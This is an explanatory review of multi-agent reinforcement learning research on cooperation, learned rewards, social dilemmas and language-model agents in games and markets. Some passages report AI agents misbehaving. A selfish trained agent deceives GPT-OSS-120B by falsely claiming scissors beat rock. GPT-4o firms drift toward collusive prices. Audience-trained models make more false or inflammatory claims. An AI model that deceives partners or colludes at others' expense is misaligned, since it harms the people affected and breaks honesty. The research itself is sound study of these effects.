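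None of the features counts apples eaten. The learned part rewards the agents at every step for standing among apples, and the private part rewards them once for eating an apple. Together, the two parts can lead agents to hold back from eating when few apples remain. Suppose an apple on the tree adds 0.01 per step to the learned reward, and eating it earns 1. When the tree is nearly full, a replacement might grow in 50 steps, so an agent that eats the apple loses 0.5 in learned reward and still comes out ahead. When the tree is almost bare, a replacement might take 300 steps, so the agent would lose 3 and does better to leave the apple.

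An agent rewarded only for eating also has some reason to spare apples, because it may want to eat later. But its partner may take whatever it spares. Under the hybrid, a spared apple gives both agents some reward as long as it stays on the tree, even if neither ever eats it.

### Results with two agents

The evaluation episodes lasted up to 5,000 steps and included three disruptions. Apples disappeared at step 1,250, regrowth slowed temporarily from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to step 3,900. Only the first resembled the disruption in the ranked recordings, so agents that had adapted only to a sudden loss of apples at step 500 should have struggled.

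Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared the hybrid with random agents, with PPO agents that got a reward of 1 for each apple, and with QMIX, the algorithm behind MAGPIE. QMIX agents with the same reward drifted towards parts of the grid without apples, so the researchers gave them 10 per apple instead. Each method played 500 episodes.

The hybrid agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes (66 out of 500), much less often than agents using any of the other methods. They also ate significantly more than the agents in all three comparisons, and their episodes lasted significantly longer, typically until the 5,000-step limit. Because they usually left the last apple, the tree kept producing, and they could go on eating after the other groups had run out.

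Their resilience scores were significantly higher than those of the random agents and ordinary PPO, but not significantly different from QMIX's. That is disappointing for a reward learned from rankings of resilience. The relative score may again be the reason, since a group that does moderately well can lose as small a share in a disruption as a group that does very well. The other results matter more to someone who cares whether the orchard survives and the agents eat.

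The agents also moved differently under each method. Pairs trained with ordinary PPO crowded into the bottom-left corner and competed for the same apples. QMIX pairs gathered in the opposite corner. Under the hybrid, one agent roamed widely while the other stayed along the right edge and harvested with little movement. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that this division of roles avoids wasted visits to the same apples, and link it to the negative weight on unequal distances.

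This pattern is the best candidate for emergent behaviour in the experiment. The agents' restraint is less surprising because the score counts the remaining apples, so the ranker already favoured runs in which apples survived. The score doesn't measure where the agents stand or which one moves more. The learned reward does compare the agents' positions, but its penalty for unequal distances only encourages both to stay near apples and doesn't require one to roam while the other sits still. The layout of the orchard can't fully explain the pattern either, since it didn't appear under the other two rewards. To find out whether the reward reliably produces such roles, one could train many new pairs, then repeat the training without the feature that compares their distances.

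### Four agents and three trees

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues then moved to a 16 by 16 grid with four agents and three trees. A tree disappears for good once the agents have picked all its apples, and regrowth stops when the orchard has 16 apples in total, so the agents can lose a large part of their supply without emptying the orchard. The researchers kept the type of reward that had won in the small orchard but inferred it again from 400 random runs in the new one. Evaluation took 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps, with a loss of apples at step 300. These are the averages:

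| Method | Resilience | Apples eaten | Episode length | Last apple eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.889 | 22.93 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.814 | 16.74 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| Random | 0.274 | 14.51 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

Collapse was about a quarter as common with the hybrid agents as with ordinary PPO. The hybrid agents' advantages in consumption and episode length were statistically significant, but their advantage in resilience was not. Resilience scores varied so much (standard deviations were about 0.4 for the hybrid and 0.47 for ordinary PPO) that 50 episodes were too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.075.

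Dividing the apples eaten by the length of the episodes gives about 11.9 per 1,000 steps for the hybrid and 11.5 for ordinary PPO, so almost all of the hybrid's extra consumption came from its longer episodes. The hybrid agents therefore probably differed from the PPO agents less in how fast they picked apples than in when or where they picked them. Random agents ate about 19.1 apples per 1,000 steps and soon had none left.

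The experiment is encouraging because it shows that researchers can search for a good configuration in a small game and reuse it in a larger one. But the comparison didn't include QMIX, which had been the closest competitor on resilience.

### How much the rankings contributed

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues use the resilience score both to rank the recordings and to evaluate the trained agents. They argue that this isn't directly circular, because during training the agents receive only the learned reward, not the score. That reward depends on the current state, while the score depends on a whole run.

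The reply is right that the agents can't exploit the score's formula directly. But the researchers fitted the learned reward to the order of the scores, so a higher score after training mostly confirms that the fit and the training worked. The other measures aren't independent of the score either. Consumption and the number of remaining apples are two of the score's four indicators, and an episode ends early when no apples remain.

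Another overlap is that the researchers chose the winning configuration partly for its high resilience, its high total reward and how rarely its agents ate the last apple, then reported the same kinds of results for it. Testing in new episodes with new disruptions removes the luck of the episodes used for selection, but not luck in training. If one of many configurations happened to produce an unusually good pair of agents, that pair would do well in new episodes too, but the same configuration might do worse if trained again. The researchers did no comparable search for the baselines, apart from the change to QMIX's reward.

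The hand-made features already point to what matters in an orchard, and a programmer might have guessed that being near plenty of apples is good. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge that the features depend on expert knowledge and partly explain the result, but add that the features don't automatically produce suitable policies without weights learned from the rankings. The hybrid beat random agents, ordinary PPO and QMIX, but none of these use the features, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rankings from that of the features. One could measure the rankings' contribution by training the same hybrid with weights chosen by hand, or with weights fitted to a randomly shuffled ranking.

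A person would also find this ranking hard to make, because the formula uses the full state of the orchard, the time of the disruption and an undisrupted run for comparison. Since the formula gives every run a number, one could fit the learned reward to those numbers directly, without comparing runs. Comparisons would become necessary if people replaced the formula, because people find it easier to pick the better of two runs than to score each one consistently. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues propose adding recordings of human behaviour in future work. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) already compares people with language-model agents in mixed-motive games with disruptions. But if the same formula ranked recordings of people, the reward would still reflect the formula's definition of a good outcome.

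The choice of formula matters because both agents received the same learned reward, produced from a single ranking of group outcomes. That reward gave them a common interest in keeping the orchard alive. They competed because of the reward for eating, which the researchers wrote by hand. The experiment is good evidence that a learned group reward can restrain selfish agents when all of them receive it, but it doesn't show what happens when one agent lacks it.

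The evaluation's closest approximation to an uncooperative partner was an agent that moved at random for 150 steps. A harder test would be to retrain one agent to maximize only its own consumption while the other kept its hybrid policy. *Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a poster on the group's earlier work, describes adding a bot that harvests unsustainably to groups of trained agents. In Chacón Chamorro's slides, the resilience score for agents trained with PPO was 0.86 when the bot stayed for 50 steps, 0.65 for 100 steps and 0.52 for 150. A selfish partner that never left and learned where the other agent was leaving apples unharvested could do more damage than a bot that followed a fixed rule.

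## Agents with different objectives trained in one environment

The two agents in the orchard had the same reward formula. When agents have different formulas, each must adapt to the others, so its behaviour depends on their objectives as well as its own. Behaviour also depends heavily on the environment, even when every agent is purely selfish.

### Selfish learners in Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of selfish agents in two video games with hand-written rewards. Both agents learned at the same time, and each treated the other as part of the environment.

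In Gathering, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and a new apple appears in the same place after a set time. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only benefit is to leave more apples for the agent that fires. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were slow to reappear or when removed agents stayed out for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful and removals were short.

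A made-up example shows why. Suppose an agent can pick at most 20 apples in 100 steps. If 10 apples grow in that time, it gets 5 when it shares them with a rival and 10 when it is alone, so removing the rival for 100 steps gains it 5 apples. Removing it for 20 steps gains only 1, which may be no more than the agent could have picked in the time it spent aiming. If 40 apples grow, the agent gets 20 with or without a rival and has no reason to fire.

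This aggression is emergent in the sense used earlier, because the reward formula doesn't mention the beam. A ranker who judged each agent only by its own apples could therefore get peaceful agents in one orchard and fighting agents in another.

In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the radius was wider. Either they met first and then went after the prey, or one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

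No single move in these games counts as cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues classified whole policies. In Gathering, they counted policies learned when apples were plentiful as cooperative and policies learned when apples were scarce as defecting. They then had the policies play each other and averaged the rewards to get a two-by-two payoff table. A game is a sequential social dilemma if this table meets the conditions for a social dilemma. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of Chicken, depending on the settings.

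Two games with the same kind of payoff table can respond differently to a change in the agents' network size. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behavior is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, picking apples peacefully hardly depends on the other agent, while hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy, while hunting together takes skill. If agents with small networks are peaceful only because they lack the skill to hit a rival, their cooperation may disappear with larger networks.

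Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, caring more about the future makes cooperation easier to sustain, but only if the partner retaliates against defection. In Gathering, the delayed reward comes from aggression, since an agent has to spend time removing its rival before it gets the extra apples.

### A target for the split of reward

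McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents different objectives. They used social value orientation, a concept from psychology that describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. It takes the form of an angle. If an agent's own reward is r and the other agents' average reward is m, then

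angle = arctan(m / r)

At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° it gets nothing while the others get something. Each agent has a target angle and trains on

U = r − w · |target angle − actual angle|

where w sets how much the target matters. Suppose an agent gets 4 and the others average 3. The actual angle is about 37°, so an agent with a target of 45° is 8° off. An agent with a target of 90° is 53° off and pays a much larger penalty.

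Unlike a weight on the others' reward, the target angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards. Rewards of 4 and 3 give the same angle as rewards of 40 and 30, so an agent with a target of 45° isn't penalized as long as everyone gets the same, however little that is. The agents in a group can't all reach a target of 90°. If one of five agents collects every apple, the other four are exactly on target and the fifth is as far from it as possible.

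### Mixed and uniform populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and wrote their objectives by hand. They drew five agents at random for each episode, so each agent kept meeting different groups while all 30 continued to learn. The agents played Cleanup, where some agents must clean the water supply, and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where a patch never recovers once it is picked bare.

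In 12 uniform populations per game, every agent had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In 80 mixed populations, each agent's target came from a bell curve with an average between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table gives the average total reward, and an equality score that reaches 1 when everyone gets the same:

| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
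|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists, with a target of 90°, earned the most reward in HarvestPatch, but a few agents collected most of it. Most agents met their target by serving the others, while a minority specialised in eating. The mixed populations with an average target of 75° earned about three quarters as much and shared it far more evenly. In Cleanup, they earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists.

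The uniform populations with a target of 45° did little better than the selfish ones. In HarvestPatch, their rewards were almost perfectly equal but low, which the formula permits.

A high total reward can be split very unequally, so McKee and colleagues also compared median rewards. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. They conclude that agents learn more general policies in diverse populations, because an agent that meets varied groups can't rely on a fixed role.

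That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate diversity. No uniform population had a target of 75°, so the best mixed populations may have done well because 75° is a better target than 90°. An agent meets a target of 75° when the others average 3.7 times its own reward, so it still has an incentive to collect some apples. The uniform and mixed populations had the same average target only at 45°. At that target, the mixed populations earned 15% more in HarvestPatch, a difference well within the variation between populations, and both types earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations with a high average target, a wider spread of targets was associated with a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch. McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

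The targets within each population also varied little. Their standard deviation was at most 11.3°, so about 95% lay within 23° of the average, and no population contained both many selfish agents and many altruists.

McKee and colleagues examined one successful population in each game, both with an average target of 75°, to see how the targets affected behaviour. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch alone. They also kept further away from other agents, which protects a patch from several agents stripping it at once. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and started cleaning while they could still see apples. The formula refers only to the split of rewards, so the distance-keeping and early cleaning are good candidates for emergent cooperation. Agents in the same population had different targets but the same partners and environment,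 so the layout is unlikely to explain the differences in behaviour.

The more generous an agent was (the higher its target), the less it tended to earn relative to the others. Agents with lower targets could eat apples that grew because someone else had cleaned. The exploitation was more severe in the one-shot pairings, where an agent trained on the sum of the payoffs got nothing against a selfish one.

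### Language models trained on their own payoffs

The agents above started as untrained networks with no social habits. Language models have already been trained on human text and then trained further, and they often cooperate in simple games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this cooperation survives ordinary reinforcement learning in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They used self-play, in which a model plays against itself, to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on hand-written payoffs. Each player was rewarded only for its own payoff, and its partner changed as fast as it did.

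One of the games was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the earlier example (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 otherwise). The prompts called the moves A and B to make the game harder to recognise. Another game, Trust-and-Split, depends on conversation. A round goes as follows:

1. Each player privately gets rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other.
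2. Each player sends the other one message.
3. Each player claims some of the ten coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to them.
4. Both players see the hands and the claims before the next round.

The players do best together if they are honest about their hands and the winner takes all the coins. One player then gets 100 and the other nothing, which averages 50 each over many hands. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

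Ordinary training produced greedy behaviour in every game and model family tested. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the models reported their hands to each other truthfully and then claimed all the coins. The rewards did not favour harming the partner; each model was trained only to increase its own payoff, against a partner trained the same way.

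Training on the sum of both payoffs fixes this as long as both players have that objective. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 each when paired together, almost the maximum. When one of them was paired with a greedy agent, it got 17.5 and the greedy agent got 50.6. The greedy agent's payoff was hardly higher than 49.9, but its partner lost almost two thirds of its own.

### Advantage Alignment

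Advantage Alignment accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns, which ordinary training ignores. Duque and colleagues developed the method for small networks, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. It assumes that the partner follows the logistic choice rule, so an agent can get its partner to make a helpful move more often by ensuring that the partner benefits from it.

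The method uses advantages. A player's advantage at a given turn is how much more it earned from then on than it would have on average. Let A₁ be the agent's advantage and A₂ its partner's. Training then gives the agent's move at turn t the weight

A₁(t) + β · γ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k)

where the sum runs over all earlier turns k, β sets the strength of the new term, and γ makes recent turns count more. One round of training has these steps:

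1. The model plays many games, in groups that share the same random events. Its opponent is the current version of itself or, half the time, an earlier one.
2. For each turn, the program estimates both players' advantages by comparing what they went on to earn with the average in the other games of the group.
3. It adds up the agent's own earlier advantages. A positive sum means that the game has recently gone well for the agent.
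4. It multiplies that sum by the partner's advantage at the current turn and adds the result, scaled by β and γ, to the agent's own advantage.
5. It adjusts the model so that moves with a positive weight become more likely and moves with a negative weight less likely.

For a simplified example, take the second round of a prisoner's dilemma with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. Suppose the agent's first-round advantage was 2 if its partner cooperated and −2 if its partner defected. In the second round, cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives its partner an advantage of 3, and defecting does the reverse. The new term is then 0.405 × 3 × 2, or 2.43, with a plus or minus sign:

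| Partner's first move | Agent's second move | Ordinary weight | With Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −1 | 1.43 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1 | −1.43 |
| Defect | Cooperate | −1 | −3.43 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 3.43 |

Ordinary training favours defecting in both cases. Advantage Alignment makes the agent more likely to return a favour and to retaliate. Lerer and Peysakhovich built reciprocity into their agent as a rule for switching between two policies, whereas with Advantage Alignment the model learns when to retaliate, and can do so in a game played through conversation. But this reciprocity isn't strictly emergent, because the training formula was designed to encourage it.

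In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents averaged 2.96 per round with each other, and 1.0 when the researchers removed the new term. Against a partner that always defected, they lost only the first round. These are the averages per round for Trust-and-Split:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum | Trained on the sum | 49.9 | 49.9 |
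| Trained on the sum | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on the sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent gained little from meeting an Advantage Alignment agent instead of another greedy agent, against which it would have earned 27.5. The last row is less favorable to Advantage Alignment, whose agents took somewhat more than their share from partners that never retaliated.

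The average of 41.6 includes two of the eight training runs in which the agents ended up greedy. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. Piche and colleagues link the failures to a growing mismatch between two parts of the training software, after which the models' language deteriorated. When they tried the method with the same settings on Olmo, a model from another family, all three runs broke down. The method therefore usually works with one family of models but isn't yet dependable.

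In the most informative test, Piche and colleagues froze an agent and trained a new, selfish one against it. The first target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, set to think only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to earn more by exploiting the model. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish agent learned to cooperate because it earned less when it acted greedily.

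The imitation methods and the orchard experiment lacked this kind of test. But the test still keeps one side fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when a selfish learner and a reciprocating learner keep adapting to each other. Advantage Alignment also needs the partner's rewards during training, although the trained agent can play without them. One company could provide these rewards for its own agents, but competitors would have to share their reward data.

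### Self-interested and moral agents set prices

Designers can also give agents an objective before they interact. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) made two versions of GPT-4o, one self-interested and one moral. They wrote a utility formula for each version, used it to solve 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and trained the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answers. In these games, the second player sees the first player's move. The training used no preference rankings, and the two versions did not train with each other.

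The self-interested agent maximises its own expected payoff. The moral agent follows a principle associated with Kant and asks how it would do if others acted as it does:

U = 0.5 · (own payoff against the expected partner) + 0.5 · (own payoff if the partner acted the same way)

In the usual prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves and a partner who cooperates half the time, cooperating gives the moral agent 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.25 and defecting gives it 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so it cooperates. Unlike the sum-trained agents, it puts no weight on its partner's payoff.

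Training had a large effect on behavior in the type of game used for training. When the first player cooperated, the original GPT-4o cooperated in return 98% of the time, the moral version 89% and the self-interested version never. People in an earlier experiment cooperated in return 31% of the time.

Lu and colleagues then had pairs of agents run two competing firms for 300 rounds. In each round both firms set a price, and a formula determined how much each one sold. At the Nash equilibrium both charge 1.47, while a single owner of both firms would charge 1.93. If the firms can pick only these two prices, the demand formula gives the following profits per round, with firm A's first:

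| | Firm B charges 1.93 | Firm B charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A charges 1.93 | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| Firm A charges 1.47 | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the firms, but here mutual cooperation means collusion, and customers pay for it.

The agents no longer changed their parameters. They adapted through their prompts, which contained the prices and profits of up to 100 recent rounds and the agent's own notes on its plans. One version of the prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. These are the average prices over the last 20 rounds:

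| Pair | Agent | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two original GPT-4o | Both | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested | Both | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral | Both | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| One of each | Self-interested | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| One of each | Moral | 1.68 | 1.49 |

The original GPT-4o, the most cooperative model in the prisoner's dilemma, also came closest to the monopoly price. Its tendency to cooperate, which benefits its partner in the prisoner's dilemma, helps it collude on price.

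In the mixed pair with the profit prompt, the moral agent charged slightly more than its partner and rarely changed its price. The self-interested agent could undercut it a little without starting a price war. At their average prices, the self-interested agent would earn about 30.5 per round and the moral one 28.5. With the undercutting prompt, the two agents charged almost the same.

The moral pair's low prices are the opposite of what its Kantian formula implies, although Lu and colleagues regard them as consistent with its Kantian preferences. A firm that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should want a high price, because 1.93 is best for both firms. If both agents maximised the moral formula in this market, they would settle at about 1.71, well above the Nash price. Yet two moral agents charged less than two self-interested ones under either prompt. Low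 prices help customers, whom the formula leaves out. The model may have learned a general idea of acting morally from its examples instead of the rule that produced them.

Prompt wording also affected the price more than the objective did. Changing the prompt moved the self-interested pair's price by 0.25 and the moral pair's by 0.20, while the two kinds of pair differed by less than 0.10 under the same prompt. With only about three runs per condition, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

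Agents whose designers have never met face a harder version of this problem, because the designers know neither the partner nor the situation in advance. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a contest in which entrants built agents around a language model and the organisers put them into unfamiliar social situations. Some tests placed an agent mostly among copies of itself, and others placed it mostly among players with a different strategy. Some agents did moderately well at negotiating, but they struggled where cooperation depended on persuading others or enforcing norms.

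### Replacing the formulas with rankings

None of these studies trains agents on different people's rankings and lets them adapt to each other. The closest they come to using human feedback is in Lu and colleagues' GPT-4o agents, since OpenAI had already trained that model with it. But that feedback was for a general assistant, and both agents in a GPT-4o pair had the same training.

Simply replacing the formulas with learned rewards would cause different problems for each method. The selfish learners in Gathering would be the least affected, because each agent uses only its own reward. Social value orientation would be the most affected, because it depends on the ratio between the agents' rewards. In the example with rewards of 4 and 3, the angle was 37°. If the rewards learned for the other agents were 10 higher, which the rankings can't rule out, the angle would be 73° for the same behaviour.

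Advantage Alignment would be unaffected by such a constant, since an advantage is a difference from an average, but it would still be sensitive to scale. Making the partner's learned reward four times too large would have the same effect on the new term as multiplying β by four. Piche and colleagues found that the agents stay greedy if β is too small. If β is too large, the agents can increase the new term by making their own advantages negative, so they learn to do badly.

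Trust-and-Split would be a convenient place to try rankings, because its true payoffs are known. One group of people could rank recorded games by how well the first player did, and another could rank the same games by how well both players did together. A program would fit a reward to each group's rankings and train two models at the same time, one on each reward. The models would be separate because self-play with a single model assumes that both sides have the same objective. Researchers could then swap the rewards between the players and train again. If the same player still did better, the advantage would come from that player's position in the game rather than from the rankings.

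## Training on votes: a redistribution game and competing language models

In the studies of mixed populations, researchers wrote the agents' objectives themselves. Two other projects used an audience as the ranker and trained on its choices between two options. In the first, a program learned a rule for dividing money that encouraged people to contribute to a common fund. In the second, language models got somewhat better at winning over customers, voters and readers, but in most cases also produced more false or inflammatory claims.

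### A game of shared investment

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses a four-player game that lasts ten rounds. In each round, every player gets coins, decides how many to pay into a common fund, and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. One player, called the head, gets 10 coins per round. The other three, called the tails, all get the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group.

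The researchers started from three simple rules. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution plus 60%. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins that they contributed. Suppose the head pays in 5 of 10 coins and each tail pays in all 4 of theirs, so that the fund grows from 17 to 27.2. The payouts are then:

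| Rule | Head | Each tail |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the equal split, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they pay in, so the game is a social dilemma. The libertarian rule removes the dilemma because players get back 1.6 coins for each one they pay in, but players who start with more also end with more. The liberal egalitarian rule helps the tails but gives the head little reason to contribute. In the example, the head would finish the round with 10 coins if they paid in nothing and 8.8 if they paid in everything.

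In an experiment with 756 players, people responded to these incentives. Contributions fell over time under the equal split. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players soon learned to contribute more, but head players didn't, and they contributed less when the tail players were poorer.

### Training a rule to win votes

Koster and colleagues wanted a rule that people would vote for. Training it on live games would have taken too long, so they used simulated players:

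1. They recorded people playing under various rules and trained neural networks to predict a person's next contribution from the game so far.
2. Groups of these simulated players played one game under the rule in training and another under the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among simpler rules.
3. Each simulated player voted for one of the two.
4. The program adjusted the rule to increase the expected number of votes. It repeated steps 2 to 4 10,000 times.
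5. New groups of people tried the finished rule, and the researchers used their games to improve the simulated players and train again.

Pilot games had shown that the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to the coins they started with. The simulated players therefore voted according to

P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 · (a − b)))

where a and b are the player's payouts under the two rules, each divided by the player's coins per round and added up over the game. If rule A pays a tail with 4 coins an extra 0.4 per round, a − b is 1 after ten rounds, and the tail votes for A with probability 0.80. The same extra payout to the head gives a probability of only 0.64.

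This is the Bradley-Terry model with the voter's own payout, suitably scaled, as the reward. Each simulated voter is therefore selfish, and the group's interests count only because all four players vote.

A rule can win votes without raising the total payout, however. Suppose a rule takes 1.2 coins per round from the head and gives 0.4 to each tail, and nobody changes their contributions. Each tail votes for the rule with probability 0.80 and the head with probability 0.16, so it gets 64% of the votes on average, although the total payout stays the same. The head's only protection is that it may stop contributing if treated badly, which would leave less for the tails.

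### What people voted for

In the main tests, groups of four people played ten rounds under each of two rules, voted, and then played four more rounds for money. The chance of getting a rule in those last rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. The learned rule won all five comparisons:

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
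| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained with selfish simulated players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The trained rule's narrowest win was against the liberal egalitarian rule, its opponent in training. The trained rule got 64.5% of the votes when all players had equal coins, but 47.4% in the most unequal groups, where the difference between the rules wasn't statistically reliable.

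The learned rule also paid players mostly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. This penalty for free riders is emergent in the sense used earlier, because the voting formula counts only the voter's own payout. The program learned to withhold money from free riders because doing so won votes.

The fourth rival shows how much the simulated players mattered. Koster and colleagues trained it in the same way, except that its simulated players learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When players had unequal numbers of coins, this rule largely neglected the head player and paid the tail players. In games with real people, the head player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. With equal numbers of coins, people liked this rule about as much as the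 one trained with players that imitated people.

The human referees had practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. Compared with the learned rule, they based payouts less on what people had contributed, and they gave the tail players too little credit for contributing generously from a small income.

People adjusted to the rule and to each other during a game, while the rule changed only between rounds of data collection. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of the same group, explains the reason for this separation. If the rule and the players learn equally fast, the rule always suits the players' past behaviour, and training can become unstable.

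The review also describes a successor called HCMD-zero, which doesn't need researchers to supply a rival. People play twice under the same rule, which starts out random, and vote for the game they preferred. Because the two games differ by chance, the votes show which payouts are popular, and the program uses this information to train the next version of the rule. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

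### Did people keep cooperating?

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a shared pool that can run out, because a fund that refills every round can't collapse for good. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, a program divides some or all of the pool among four players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Every unit returned becomes 1.4 units. If the program hands out everything, the players must return about 71% to refill the pool. If the pool reaches zero, the game ends.

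This time the researchers trained the program to maximise the players' total earnings instead of their votes. They again used simulated players in place of people during training. They then compared the learned rule with an equal split, payments in proportion to each player's last return, and an even mixture of the two. Players didn't know that the game would last 40 rounds.

With the equal split, only 5% of groups still had a pool at the end, and with the mixture 30% did. With proportional payments, 60% of groups still had a pool, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so had nothing to return and could not rejoin. With the learned rule, 65% of groups still had a pool, and in more than half of those groups all four players were still active. Total earnings under the learned rule were about 150% higher than under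 proportional payments, and were divided more equally.

The learned rule shared the pool more equally when it was full. When a player returned too little, the rule usually cut them off for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer to bring them back. This resembles the retaliate-and-forgive strategies that sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here the rule punishes on behalf of the group.

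Cooperation also grew with experience. In a later experiment, groups played three games in a row, each about 27 rounds long. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under an improved version of the learned rule, but fell under proportional payments. Cooperation therefore lasted through a single session with the rule in force, but the experiment didn't test whether people would keep returning their share for weeks, or after the program stopped enforcing it.

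Higher earnings didn't make the rule more popular. Koster and colleagues had also built a simple imitation of it that pays in proportion to returns until the pool is nearly full, then moves towards equal shares. The equal part has a weight of

w = (pool / 200)²²

which is 0.32 when the pool holds 190 units and about 0.002 when it holds 150. The improved learned rule earned players more than this formula did. But when groups rated the one rule they had just played under, the formula came out as fairer, easier to understand and more attractive to play with again. A ranker that counts total earnings would therefore put the two rules in the opposite order from the players' ratings. The comparison favoured the formula in one respect, because players had read an explanation of how it worked, while for the learned rule they had read only what it aimed to do.

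### Language models that compete for an audience

The voters in the redistribution game had played under both rules before they chose between them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over an audience that only reads messages. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news story. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the article. In the sales task, training went as follows:

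1. The model reads a real product description and writes two sales pitches, each after some private reasoning.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays 20 customers with different personalities. Each comments on the pitches and chooses one.
3. The model trains to reproduce the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning that led to it. The program discards the other pitch.

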